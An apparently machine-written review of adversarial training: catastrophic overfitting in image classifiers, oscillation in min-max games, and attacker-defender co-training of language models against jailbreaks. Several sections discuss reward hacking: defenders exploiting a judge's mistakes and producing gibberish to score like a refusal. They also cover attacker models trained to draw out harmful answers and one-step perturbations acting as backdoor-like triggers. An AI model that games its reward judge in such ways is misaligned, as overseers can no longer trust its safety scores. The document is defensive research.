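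Random starts only postpone the collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that random starts fail at larger ε, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) reports that N-FGSM, a later method that adds noise to the attack, does too. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step attack other than the fast gradient sign method.

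A collapsed network can recover. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a network trained without random starts, with a switch to a many-step attack for a few batches whenever a collapse began. The network collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust.

### Weight drift that the training loss barely registers

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on one-step attacks without random starts. In one run, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. To examine the collapse at a much finer scale, Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their exponential moving average (EMA). This average moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights after each update, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates.

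Most of the collapse took place between two consecutive saves:

| Measurement on the current weights | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under the ten-step attack | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between training-attack and ten-step directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of zero means the training attack now pushes the image in a direction unrelated to the one that fools the network. Images that fool the network still exist close to the original, but the local gradient no longer leads to them, a problem called gradient masking. Training continues on attacks that have become harmless, so the network is in effect learning from ordinary images, and its accuracy on those improves. Robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack was also misleading, rising to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network.

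The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, a brief warning that measurements taken once per epoch would miss. Individual images also failed in a partly predictable order, starting with those the network had classified by the smallest margins.

The averaged weights kept a robust accuracy of 44% to 46% throughout. Pan used them to test what the training loss registers, by moving in a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar w$ to the current weights w:

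$$w(a) = \bar w + a\,(w - \bar w), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

At each point Pan recomputed the training attack and measured both the training loss and the robust accuracy. For the pairs of weights saved after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value along the line, and the steepest drop began when a was about 0.6 to 0.8. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along every line and was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the weights drifted in a direction that hardly changes the training loss, rather than toward a better solution, so gradient descent did almost nothing to bring them back.

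The 7.5% figure may understate the change in the loss. Pan's training used heavily smoothed labels, which spread part of the target probability over the wrong classes. If the loss was measured with these labels, it can't fall below about 1.4 even for a perfect network, so a 7.5% change could be a sizeable share of the loss that training can still remove.

### Resetting the weights to their average

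If the average of the weights stays robust, the developer can return to it. After each epoch, Pan measures accuracy under the ten-step attack on 1,000 held-out images, and replaces the weights with their average if accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. In one run, this threshold led to a final robust accuracy of 50.6%. With a ten-point threshold, the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already contaminated, and the final robust accuracy was 7.9%.

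Resetting didn't fix the plain one-step training in which Pan had studied the collapse. Final robust accuracy there was 38.3%, about the same as the 37.3% in an existing benchmark, because the average eventually drifts too. In the benchmark's records, the average later collapsed in 4 of the 11 CIFAR-10 runs that had collapsed, and in all nine such CIFAR-100 runs that Pan could recover.

The method needs a training procedure that keeps the averaged weights robust. Pan's procedure adds two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs with this procedure still collapsed without resets, while none of four collapsed with them. A reset at a fixed epoch rescued one of the collapsing runs almost as well, which suggests that the benefit came from the averaged weights rather than the detection rule. But zero collapses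 in four runs is, by Pan's calculation, compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

Weight averaging also improves many-step training. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| Many-step with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
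| Pan's one-step method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

Pan's method takes about half as long as many-step training. The runs behind the CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet figures had no resets, so those results come from the penalties and the choice of settings.

### Does the network learn a backdoor?

A backdoored network has learned to respond to a trigger, such as a small pattern an attacker added to some training images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that one-step perturbations can act as weak triggers. The one-step attack uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about that label. A network that learns to use this information can classify attacked images correctly without becoming robust.

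In one of their collapsed networks, accuracy was 76.6% under the one-step attack and zero under a ten-step attack. When they added a penalty that discouraged perturbations of the same class from sharing a pattern, the collapse didn't occur, and accuracy under the ten-step attack ended at 34.0%. This supports the trigger account, but the penalty may also have stabilised training in another way. Zhao and colleagues themselves found that after a collapse the perturbations of different classes overlapped almost completely, so any class-specific trigger must be a small part of them.

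In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) caused the collapse by altering the training images, using features that help ordinary classification but aren't enough for robustness. This suggests that the collapse depends partly on the data, not only on the attack's step size.

Pan agrees with Zhao and colleagues that the training attack stops producing hard examples while accuracy on ordinary images recovers or improves, but they disagree about the cause. If the network is learning a useful trigger, the training loss should fall. Pan found no lower loss at the collapsed end of the line, although the smoothed labels weaken this evidence.

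Zhao and colleagues also locate the damage differently from Pan. They found unusually large weights in collapsed networks, and penalising those weights prevented the collapse in all three of their runs. Pan restored the parts of a network that had changed most, but accuracy under the ten-step attack rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. Pan therefore thinks the damage is spread throughout the network. These results don't contradict each other outright, because a penalty during training could still prevent damage that can't be repaired piece by piece afterwards.

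The experiments also used different settings, so the two accounts may describe different collapses. Zhao and colleagues' main tests allowed perturbations of 16/255, twice Pan's limit, and used attacks with random or accumulated starting points. A direct comparison would measure how well the perturbation alone predicts the label at each point on Pan's line between the averaged and collapsed weights. If the trigger account is right, these predictions should become more accurate as robustness falls.

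### What a developer has to measure

Neither a falling training loss nor success against a weak attack shows that a network is robust. The checks differ in what they can detect:

| Check | Robust overfitting | Catastrophic overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | No | No |
| One-step attack on new images | Yes, in one-step training | No |
| Many-step attack on training images | No | Usually |
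| Many-step attack on new images | Yes | Usually |

Even the last check can fail. One of Pan's collapsed networks kept 59.2% accuracy under a ten-step attack on the held-out images, but on the test images it scored 25.6% under a 50-step attack and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. Pan attributes the gap to the network memorising the held-out distribution, but the attacks were also different, so the ten-step attack may have been too weak. A final test needs both stronger attacks and images that weren't used to choose the network.

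### Little direct evidence in language models

Xhonneux and colleagues ran the closest test of catastrophic overfitting in a language model. They replaced their usual ten-step attack on the prompt's embeddings with a single step of the largest allowed size, the setting that most readily causes collapse in image classifiers. The two-billion-parameter Gemma model became about as robust as with ten steps and lost slightly more of its general ability. They report no collapse, but their main training runs with this method lasted only 360 updates, whereas Pan's networks trained for about 20 epochs before collapsing. Longer training might give a different result.

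Studies of language models used as classifiers have also found that robustness improves with further adversarial training, rather than declining as it does in robust overfitting. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), attack success rates fell from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks after five rounds of adversarial training. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size, and the gains held against a stronger version of the training attack. *Improving robustness of language models from a geometry-aware perspective* (2022) reports that accuracy under attack tended to rise slowly with more epochs.

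*Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) found a different kind of robustness loss. The researchers trained BERT to keep its answer when an attacker replaced words with synonyms, and the success rate of those attacks fell from 36% to 11%. But the success rate of attacks that used antonyms, which change the meaning and should change the answer, rose from 56% to 63%. The trained model kept its answer too often, so the loss was a trade-off between two kinds of error rather than a collapse.

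These results don't rule out either effect in language models. To look for them, researchers would have to continue adversarial training well after the training loss levels off, and test each saved version with stronger attacks on requests the model hasn't seen.

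## Why do min-max games oscillate, and what makes them settle?

When the attacker is also a model in training, each side's improvement changes the other side's best choice. Plain gradient training can then circle or spiral without settling, even in games simple enough to solve by hand. In simple games, looking ahead, averaging, adding penalties and replaying old attacks all help training settle. The theory guarantees much less for large neural networks, but it explains why developers replay old attacks and keep models close to a reference model.

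### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In adversarial training, the defender picks a model to lower the loss, and the attacker picks attacks to raise it. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's current strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone.

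An equilibrium is pure if each player always takes the same action, and mixed if a player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium if the players can mix.

### Circling in the game xy

Suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players take a gradient step of size η at the same moment, the new values are

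$$x' = x - \eta y, \qquad y' = y + \eta x$$

This step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so it always ends slightly further from the equilibrium. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². With a step size η of 0.1, the factor is 1.01, and the distance doubles about every 139 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral, but no step size makes it move inwards.

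If the players alternate, the second player responds to x′ instead of x. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, so the players move around an ellipse. At a step size of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%, and one lap takes about 63 steps. The average of the points they visit converges to the equilibrium, but averaging doesn't produce convergence when the players step simultaneously, because the spiral grows too fast.

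The extragradient method makes the players converge without averaging. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and applies that gradient from the original point:

$$x' = x - \eta(y + \eta x), \qquad y' = y + \eta(x - \eta y)$$

The extra terms pull both numbers towards zero. Each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η² + η⁴, or 0.9901, so the distance halves about every 139 steps. The method needs two gradients per step, while optimistic methods need only one because they reuse the previous gradient for the look-ahead. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, prove that the averaged points of both methods have an error proportional to 1/k after k steps. Their proof covers smooth convex-concave games, in which the loss is convex in the minimiser's variables and concave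 in the maximiser's.

A small penalty can have the same effect. Adding 0.05x² − 0.05y² to the game penalises each player for moving away from zero. Simultaneous steps of size 0.1 then multiply the squared distance by 0.99² + 0.1², which is again 0.9901. The KL penalty in RLHF plays a similar role. But if its reference model is not the equilibrium of the original game, the penalty also moves the point where the players settle.

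Gidel and colleagues tried look-ahead and averaging on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Two standard measures of image quality improved by a modest 4–6%, so the techniques have some value outside toy games.

### Two attacks and one guard

A defender can guard against attack A or attack B, and loses 1 if the attacker uses the other one:

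| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard against A | 0 | 1 |
| Guard against B | 1 | 0 |

If the defender guards against A, the attacker switches to B. The defender then guards against B, the attacker returns to A, and the cycle never ends. At the equilibrium, both players choose each option half the time, and half of the attacks succeed. If the defender guards against A with probability p and the attacker uses A with probability q, the expected loss is

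$$\tfrac{1}{2} - 2\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Apart from its sign, scale and centre, this is the game xy, so gradient steps on the two probabilities circle in the same way.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that approximate equilibria exist when both the classifier and the attacker can randomise, and suggests that randomised classifiers could be substantially more robust. But randomising is a weak defence against an attacker who can retry. In the two-attack game, an attacker with ten independent tries succeeds at least once 99.9% of the time.

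A model that resists both attacks ends the cycle, because the attacker gains nothing by switching. But training on only the latest attack may not find that model, since a model that guards only against A does just as well against A. Suppose that resisting both attacks adds 0.1 to a model's loss, perhaps because it refuses more harmless requests. Against A alone, the model that guards only against A has a loss of 0 and the model that resists both has a loss of 0.1, so best responses keep cycling. Against an equal mix of A and B, their losses are 0.5 and 0.1, so training on both attacks together favours the model that resists both.

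### Replaying old attacks

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player chooses a best response in every round to the opponent's whole record of past actions. In the original two-attack game, the players still switch actions, but they stay with each one for longer and longer, and the overall frequencies approach one half. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the average strategies converge to equilibrium in every finite zero-sum game.

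A developer who trains the defender on a pool of all earlier attacks follows the defender's half of this procedure. Training against a population of different attackers has a similar effect, because the defender faces several attacks at once. According to *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), DeepMind used a variant called prioritised fictitious self-play to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft. However, Robinson's theorem concerns the average of past strategies. In safety training, using that average would mean picking an old defender at random for each request, whereas developers usually deploy a single model.

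Convergence can also be very slow. Researchers measure it by the total amount the two players could still gain by switching strategies. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that this gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$ after t rounds, so a tenfold reduction would take a hundred times as many rounds. The conjecture holds for some games, including the two-attack game with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, disproved the general conjecture with a game in which each player has ten actions and the gap shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$.

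Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then proved that the exponent of t can be arbitrarily close to zero. In their game with 76 actions per player, the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. These games are artificial, and replaying real attacks may work much faster, but no general theorem guarantees that a practical number of rounds will be enough.

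### Good learners still cycle

Regret measures how much better a player would have done, on average, with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A no-regret learner drives its regret towards zero whatever the opponent does. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of such learners, including multiplicative weights, the rule group DRO uses to update its group weights.

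"Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning" studies zero-sum games in which both players learn by follow-the-regularized-leader. It proves that if the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, then from almost any starting point they return arbitrarily close to where they started, infinitely often. In other games, the players drop the actions that no equilibrium uses and then usually cycle among the rest. They can converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and it is pure. Their average strategies still converge in every case, so low regret doesn't show that the current model has settled. The proof uses continuous time, equivalent to infinitely small steps. With finite simultaneous steps, the players can do worse and spiral outward, as they do in the game xy.

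### Adversarial training that never becomes robust

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) found a similar cycle in a linear classifier (*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*). The attacker can shift each feature by up to ε. A feature is non-robust if its average value in each class is within ε of zero, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its connection with the class.

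Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to ε = 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker moves the averages to −0.01 and 0.01, so a classifier fitted to the attacked data gives it a negative weight. The attacker then moves the averages to 0.03 and −0.03, and the next classifier makes the weight positive again.

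Balcan and colleagues proved that this game has an equilibrium, and that the equilibrium classifier is unique and ignores every non-robust feature. One equilibrium attack shifts each non-robust feature's average exactly to zero, so the feature carries no information about the class on average. Alternating best responses never produce this attack, because the attacker always shifts by the full ε.

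In a test with about 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that predicted the label correctly 70% of the time, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on unaltered data and 0% under attack. When Balcan and colleagues instead substituted the formula for the worst attack into the loss and minimised the result directly, the classifier reached 70% accuracy both on unaltered data and under attack.

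Alternating training did worse the more the defender adapted between attacks. On images of the digits 0 and 1, the two methods were about equally robust when the defender took one gradient step per attack. With two steps, alternating training lost about 10 points of robust accuracy, and with three it lost almost 20. Danskin's theorem may explain this, because it covers only steps taken against a fresh attack. The usual many-step training of image classifiers uses a fresh attack for each step, so the cycle is a greater concern for procedures that train a defender to convergence on one batch of attacks before collecting the next.

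### Should attacker and defender share a loss?

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the usual objective gives the attacker the wrong loss. The attacker wants to raise classification error and the defender wants to lower it, but this error is 0 or 1 for each image and so has no useful gradient. Developers replace it with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right class. With suitable scaling, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can limit the error by lowering cross-entropy. However, the attacker can raise cross-entropy without causing any errors.

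In their example with ten classes, one perturbation leaves the right class at 11% and every other class at 10% or less. Another gives the right class 49% and a wrong class 51%. The cross-entropies are 2.21 and 0.71, so an attacker that maximizes cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, even though the model still classifies that input correctly and would misclassify the second.

Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. Their method, BETA, searches once for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the result. The players now optimise different losses, so the game is no longer zero-sum. Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images was as follows, where "best" means the version chosen by early stopping and APGD is a refined form of the many-step attack:

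| Training | 40-step attack, best | 40-step attack, final | APGD, best | APGD, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many-step | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| BETA | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |

BETA nearly removed the late decline in robustness, which Robey and colleagues take as evidence that the wrong loss causes robust overfitting. But BETA's best version was no more robust than the best version from many-step training. Stopping many-step training early therefore worked as well, with one search per image instead of BETA's nine. The size of the decline is also uncertain, because APGD found fewer errors in the final many-step network than the plainer attack did.

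For language models there is another reason to give the players different rewards. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a zero-sum attacker would earn its reward by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. This changes the players' actual goals, whereas in Robey and colleagues' argument those goals are still opposed and only the training losses differ. An equilibrium therefore shows only that the defender does well against an attacker with that particular reward.

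Paulus and colleagues prove that their game has a unique equilibrium. The proof uses KL penalties and assumes that the defender can choose its answer to each prompt separately, so the best answer to a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends it. Real networks share weights between prompts, so improving one answer can make another worse. The proof also lets the best answer depend on the original request and whether it was harmful, but the defender sees only the attacker's rewording.

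### What carries over to large networks

Outside convex-concave games, an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose one player picks x between 0 and 1 to minimise (x − y)², and the other picks y in the same range to maximise it. The first player wants to match y and the second wants to move away from x, so at least one of them always gains by changing their choice. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) therefore studies approximate local equilibria, where neither player can gain much by a small change. These always exist for smooth losses, but finding one is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general algorithm.

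They also proved that an algorithm that can only query the loss and its gradient can need a number of queries exponential in the number of dimensions. Finding an approximate local minimum takes far fewer queries, because each improvement lowers the loss, so a path of improvements can't return to its start as it can in a min-max game.

Their proof required constraints that tie the two players' choices together, but in adversarial training the attacker's limits usually don't depend on the defender's weights. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) showed that the problem remains PPAD-hard when each player has separate limits. These results rule out a fast method that works for every smooth game, unless all of PPAD is easy. They don't show that any particular network is hard to train. Finding a local equilibrium also wouldn't guarantee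 robustness, since a very different attack might still succeed.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) prove in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* that alternating gradient steps reach an approximate equilibrium with high probability when each player is a sufficiently wide two-layer network and the loss is strongly convex-concave in the networks' outputs. The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of inputs per example. For 50,000 small colour photographs with 3,072 inputs each, that ratio is about 40 billion, before any constants. The theorem doesn't cover language models of the size and depth in use.

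The two-attack game suggests a check for networks of any size that takes little compute. After each update in the game, the defender has zero loss against the latest attack but has become vulnerable to the previous one. A developer can tell this cycle from real progress by saving earlier attackers and continuing to test against them.

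## How stable is joint training of attacker and defender language models?

Researchers have trained attacker and defender language models together in several ways without the defender breaking down. How safe the defender becomes depends heavily on the methods used to judge answers and smooth training updates. Reinforcement learning also tends to narrow the attacker to a few similar attacks, a problem called diversity collapse that the usual reward curves don't show.

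### One round of co-training

Co-training updates both models in the same run, so each adapts to the other. In AdvGame, the method of Paulus and colleagues, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw a seed request, which is either harmful or harmless.
2. Have the attacker rewrite it in two ways. It tries to get an answer to a harmful seed and a refusal of a harmless one.
3. Have a judge, another language model, check that each rewrite keeps the meaning of the seed.
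4. Have the defender write two answers to each faithful rewrite, without seeing the seed.
5. Have the judge pick the better answer in each pair. For a harmful seed, this is the one that better steers the user towards something safe and related. For a harmless seed, it is the more helpful one.
6. Have the judge compare the two rewrites by their winning answers, using the opposite test. For a harmful seed, the better rewrite is the one that drew more help from the defender.
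7. Update each model with a DPO step on its own comparisons.

Each seed therefore produces at most two comparisons for the defender and one for the attacker. If only one rewrite is faithful, it wins automatically. The harmless seeds matter because a defender trained only on harmful requests could earn full reward by refusing everything.

Paulus and colleagues generate the prompts and answers during training with exponential moving averages of the two models' weights, not with the current weights. They keep these averages as the final attacker and defender.

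### Four designs

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Self-RedTeam first appeared in 2025, before AdvGame. Two later methods train separate attacker and defender models with GRPO. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) updates the two models in alternating phases. AdvGRPO, from *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), switches between them every ten steps.

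| Method | Models | Attacker's main reward | Algorithm | Attacker's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One, shared | The defender's reward with its sign reversed | REINFORCE++ | None |
| AdvGame | Two | Help with harmful seeds, deflection of harmless ones | Online DPO | None, except that the Llama attacker has its refusals removed |
| MAGIC | Two | The defender's reward with its sign reversed | GRPO | Fine-tuning on example attacks with reasoning |
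| AdvGRPO | Two | Attack success, plus the quality of the prompt | GRPO | Reinforcement learning against a fixed model |

Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory, but the same weights then receive opposite reward signals. Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalise each role's rewards separately. Paulus and colleagues object that a model which can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. Wen and colleagues expect the two roles' gradients to conflict. The latter two groups report better safety than Self-RedTeam, but their methods differ from it in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a model.

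Liu et al. and Wen et al. also prove that a defender at equilibrium gives safe answers, because it could always refuse instead. "Safe" here means scored as safe by the reward model, and the proofs don't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

### How much safer the defenders became

All four groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The table gives its ASR on two fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, WildJailbreak and DAN. The AdvGRPO row is for an attacker of the same size as the defender:

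| Method | WildJailbreak, before | WildJailbreak, after | DAN, before | DAN, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% | 48.9% | 39.0% | 22.2% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% | 8.5% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC | 70.1% | 19.8% | 32.7% | 4.3% |
| AdvGRPO | 85.9% | 31.7% | 39.3% | 25.7% |

Every method made the model safer, but we can't use the table to rank them. The untrained model is the same in every row, yet its ASR on WildJailbreak ranges from 69.6% to 86.4%. The groups used different judges to decide which answers were harmful. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied AdvGame's scores into their own comparison, where the untrained model's ASR is 16 points higher than in the AdvGame paper.

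Results for Self-RedTeam vary even more. Liu and colleagues report that it cut the attack success rate on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus and colleagues tested a released Self-RedTeam model and measured 36.3% both before and after training. Wen and colleagues measured 32.7% before and 32.3% after. The released model may come from an earlier version of the method.

A defender can also learn to fool the classifier that provides its training rewards. Wen and colleagues used the same classifier, Qwen3Guard, for training rewards and for most safety tests. Liu and colleagues checked for this problem by training with Qwen3Guard and testing with another classifier, WildGuard. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 44.1%, slightly lower than when WildGuard was used for both, so their gains don't seem to come from fooling one classifier.

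Results vary more for attacks that adapt to the defender. AdvGame lowered the success rate of PAIR, in which a language model refines its prompt over several tries, from 45.0% to 7.2%. It lowered the success rate of GCG, the gradient-guided search for attack strings, from 61.6% to 25.3%. AdvGame trains only on readable prompts, so the smaller improvement against GCG is unsurprising. Attacks that use long conversations remained effective against the other defenders. An automated multi-turn attack succeeded on 80% of requests against Self-RedTeam, compared with 88% before training. In a version of that test with ten strategies per request, MAGIC lowered the attack's success rate from 94.9% to 85.4%.

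### When nonsense counts as a win

The scoring guide that Paulus and colleagues gave their judge shows how a zero-sum game could reward the attacker for making the defender produce gibberish. For a harmful request, the guide scores both unreadable text and a direct harmful answer between 0 and 2 out of 10. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's score, it would get about the same reward for causing either. Gibberish might be easier to cause, and training on such cases would teach the defender little about refusing.

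The reward formula in Self-RedTeam weakens this incentive without removing it. The defender gains or loses one amount for a harmless or harmful answer, and another for refusing correctly or incorrectly. Suppose both amounts are 1, and the classifier labels gibberish as harmless and as not a refusal. The rewards for a harmful request are then:

| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
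|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |

The attacker still does best when it gets a harmful answer, but if it can't get one, it does better with gibberish than with a refusal. MAGIC's safety reward has the same form.

AdvGRPO also gives the two models opposite rewards for attack success, but its formula pays nothing for gibberish:

$$A = \frac{a\,(c+d)}{200}$$

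The judge scores how well the answer matches the attacker's goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), each from 0 to 10. Gibberish scores zero on a, so A is zero too. A zero-sum reward therefore doesn't always create the problem, which depends on how the judge scores gibberish.

However, this formula lets the defender game the reward instead. On a harmful request, the defender's reward is 1 − A, so gibberish scores as high as a good refusal. Bullwinkel and colleagues prevent one form of this by giving the defender no reward if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script.

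Paulus and colleagues argue this point without reporting a zero-sum version of AdvGame, so none of this shows how often gibberish would appear in practice. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC both produced safer defenders with zero-sum rewards, so the incentive evidently doesn't always ruin training.

### What AdvGame's results depend on

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time and trained Qwen2.5-7B again. The table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak, DAN and HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that here comes with ready-made jailbreaks:

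| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Pointwise judge | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No moving average | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Removing the moving average of the weights hurt the results most. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without it the models overfit to recent changes. With the average, each model trains on text from slower-changing versions of itself and its opponent, which should reduce the cycling seen in simple min-max games. But the averaged weights also serve as the final defender, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from steadier training data and how much from smoother final weights. In Pan's image classifiers, the averaged weights stayed robust for a while after the current weights had collapsed, so smoother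 final weights could account for part of the gain.

It is unclear how much averaging Paulus and colleagues used. They give a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step and so reflects roughly the last 20 updates. But their printed formula applies the 95% to the new weights, which would leave almost no averaging. Removing the averaging had a large effect, which suggests that the usual meaning is the right one.

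AdvGame's normal judge compares two answers and picks one, while a pointwise judge scores each answer separately. With pointwise scores, both models earned higher rewards on held-out prompts, but the defender was less safe on all three tests. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, which means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. A smaller judge also produced higher rewards. Rising rewards are therefore poor evidence of progress when they come from the same judge used in training.

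Using a fixed attacker, which had learned only to format its output correctly, did the least damage. The attack success rate against the defender nearly doubled on WildJailbreak but rose by only 0.4 points on HarmBench. Paulus and colleagues report one figure per version, so the HarmBench difference could easily be noise.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Liu and colleagues found a larger benefit from an attacker that keeps learning. Using only reinforcement learning, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model either on a fixed set of attacks or by self-play. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 51.4% after training on fixed attacks and 27.2% after self-play. The model trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfectly safe against them, which suggests that it overfitted.

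In MAGIC, by contrast, the defender trained jointly with the attacker had a higher attack success rate (ASR) on WildJailbreak (19.8%) than a defender trained against a frozen attacker or one trained on plain harmful requests with no attacker (both 12.7%). However, those two defenders refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, and the one trained without an attacker refused about half of them. Training the attacker therefore seems to have improved the balance between safety and helpfulness rather than safety alone.

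### Is GRPO unstable?

Paulus and colleagues also built a GRPO version of AdvGame. Its rewards fluctuated strongly, and the defender's reward on held-out prompts became erratic and declined. The finished Qwen defender had attack success rates of 14.9% on HarmBench, 22.3% on WildJailbreak and 31.7% on DAN, all well above the DPO version's. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better settings or rewards might help.

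That comparison changed the judge as well as the algorithm, because the GRPO version used pointwise scores. The fairer comparison is with the DPO version that also used pointwise scores. Against that version, GRPO was safer on WildJailbreak (22.3% against 30.8%), about equal on HarmBench and less safe on DAN. The judge may therefore explain much of the gap that Paulus and colleagues attribute to GRPO.

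The moving average had opposite effects on the two algorithms. When Paulus and colleagues used averaged models to generate the text for GRPO, the ASR rose to 55.6% on WildJailbreak and to 63.7% on DAN, compared with 36.3% for the untrained model. GRPO works best on answers from the current model, whereas DPO can learn from answers that another model wrote. The GRPO version failed differently on a Llama model, where the ASR on WildJailbreak fell to 1.5% but the model refused more than half of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

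Bullwinkel and colleagues report that GRPO can be stable, and their recipe adds three things:

- **A pretrained attacker.** If the attacker starts out weak, almost every attack fails and the defender has nothing to learn. They first trained the attacker against GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. For a seven-billion-parameter attacker, this raised the success rate on held-out requests from 15.8% to 72.5%.
- **Alternating updates.** One model stays fixed while the other trains for ten steps.
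- **Separately normalised rewards.** The attacker earns one reward for success and another, with half the weight, for a prompt that is coherent and faithful to the goal.

Normalising each reward separately keeps the one with the larger spread from dominating the sum. Suppose half the attacks in a group score 0 for success and half score 1, while half score 0.7 for prompt quality and half score 0.8. The standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05. If prompt quality has half the weight of success, its contribution to a plain weighted sum varies only a twentieth as much. If each reward is first divided by its own standard deviation, the contribution of prompt quality varies half as much, in line with its weight.

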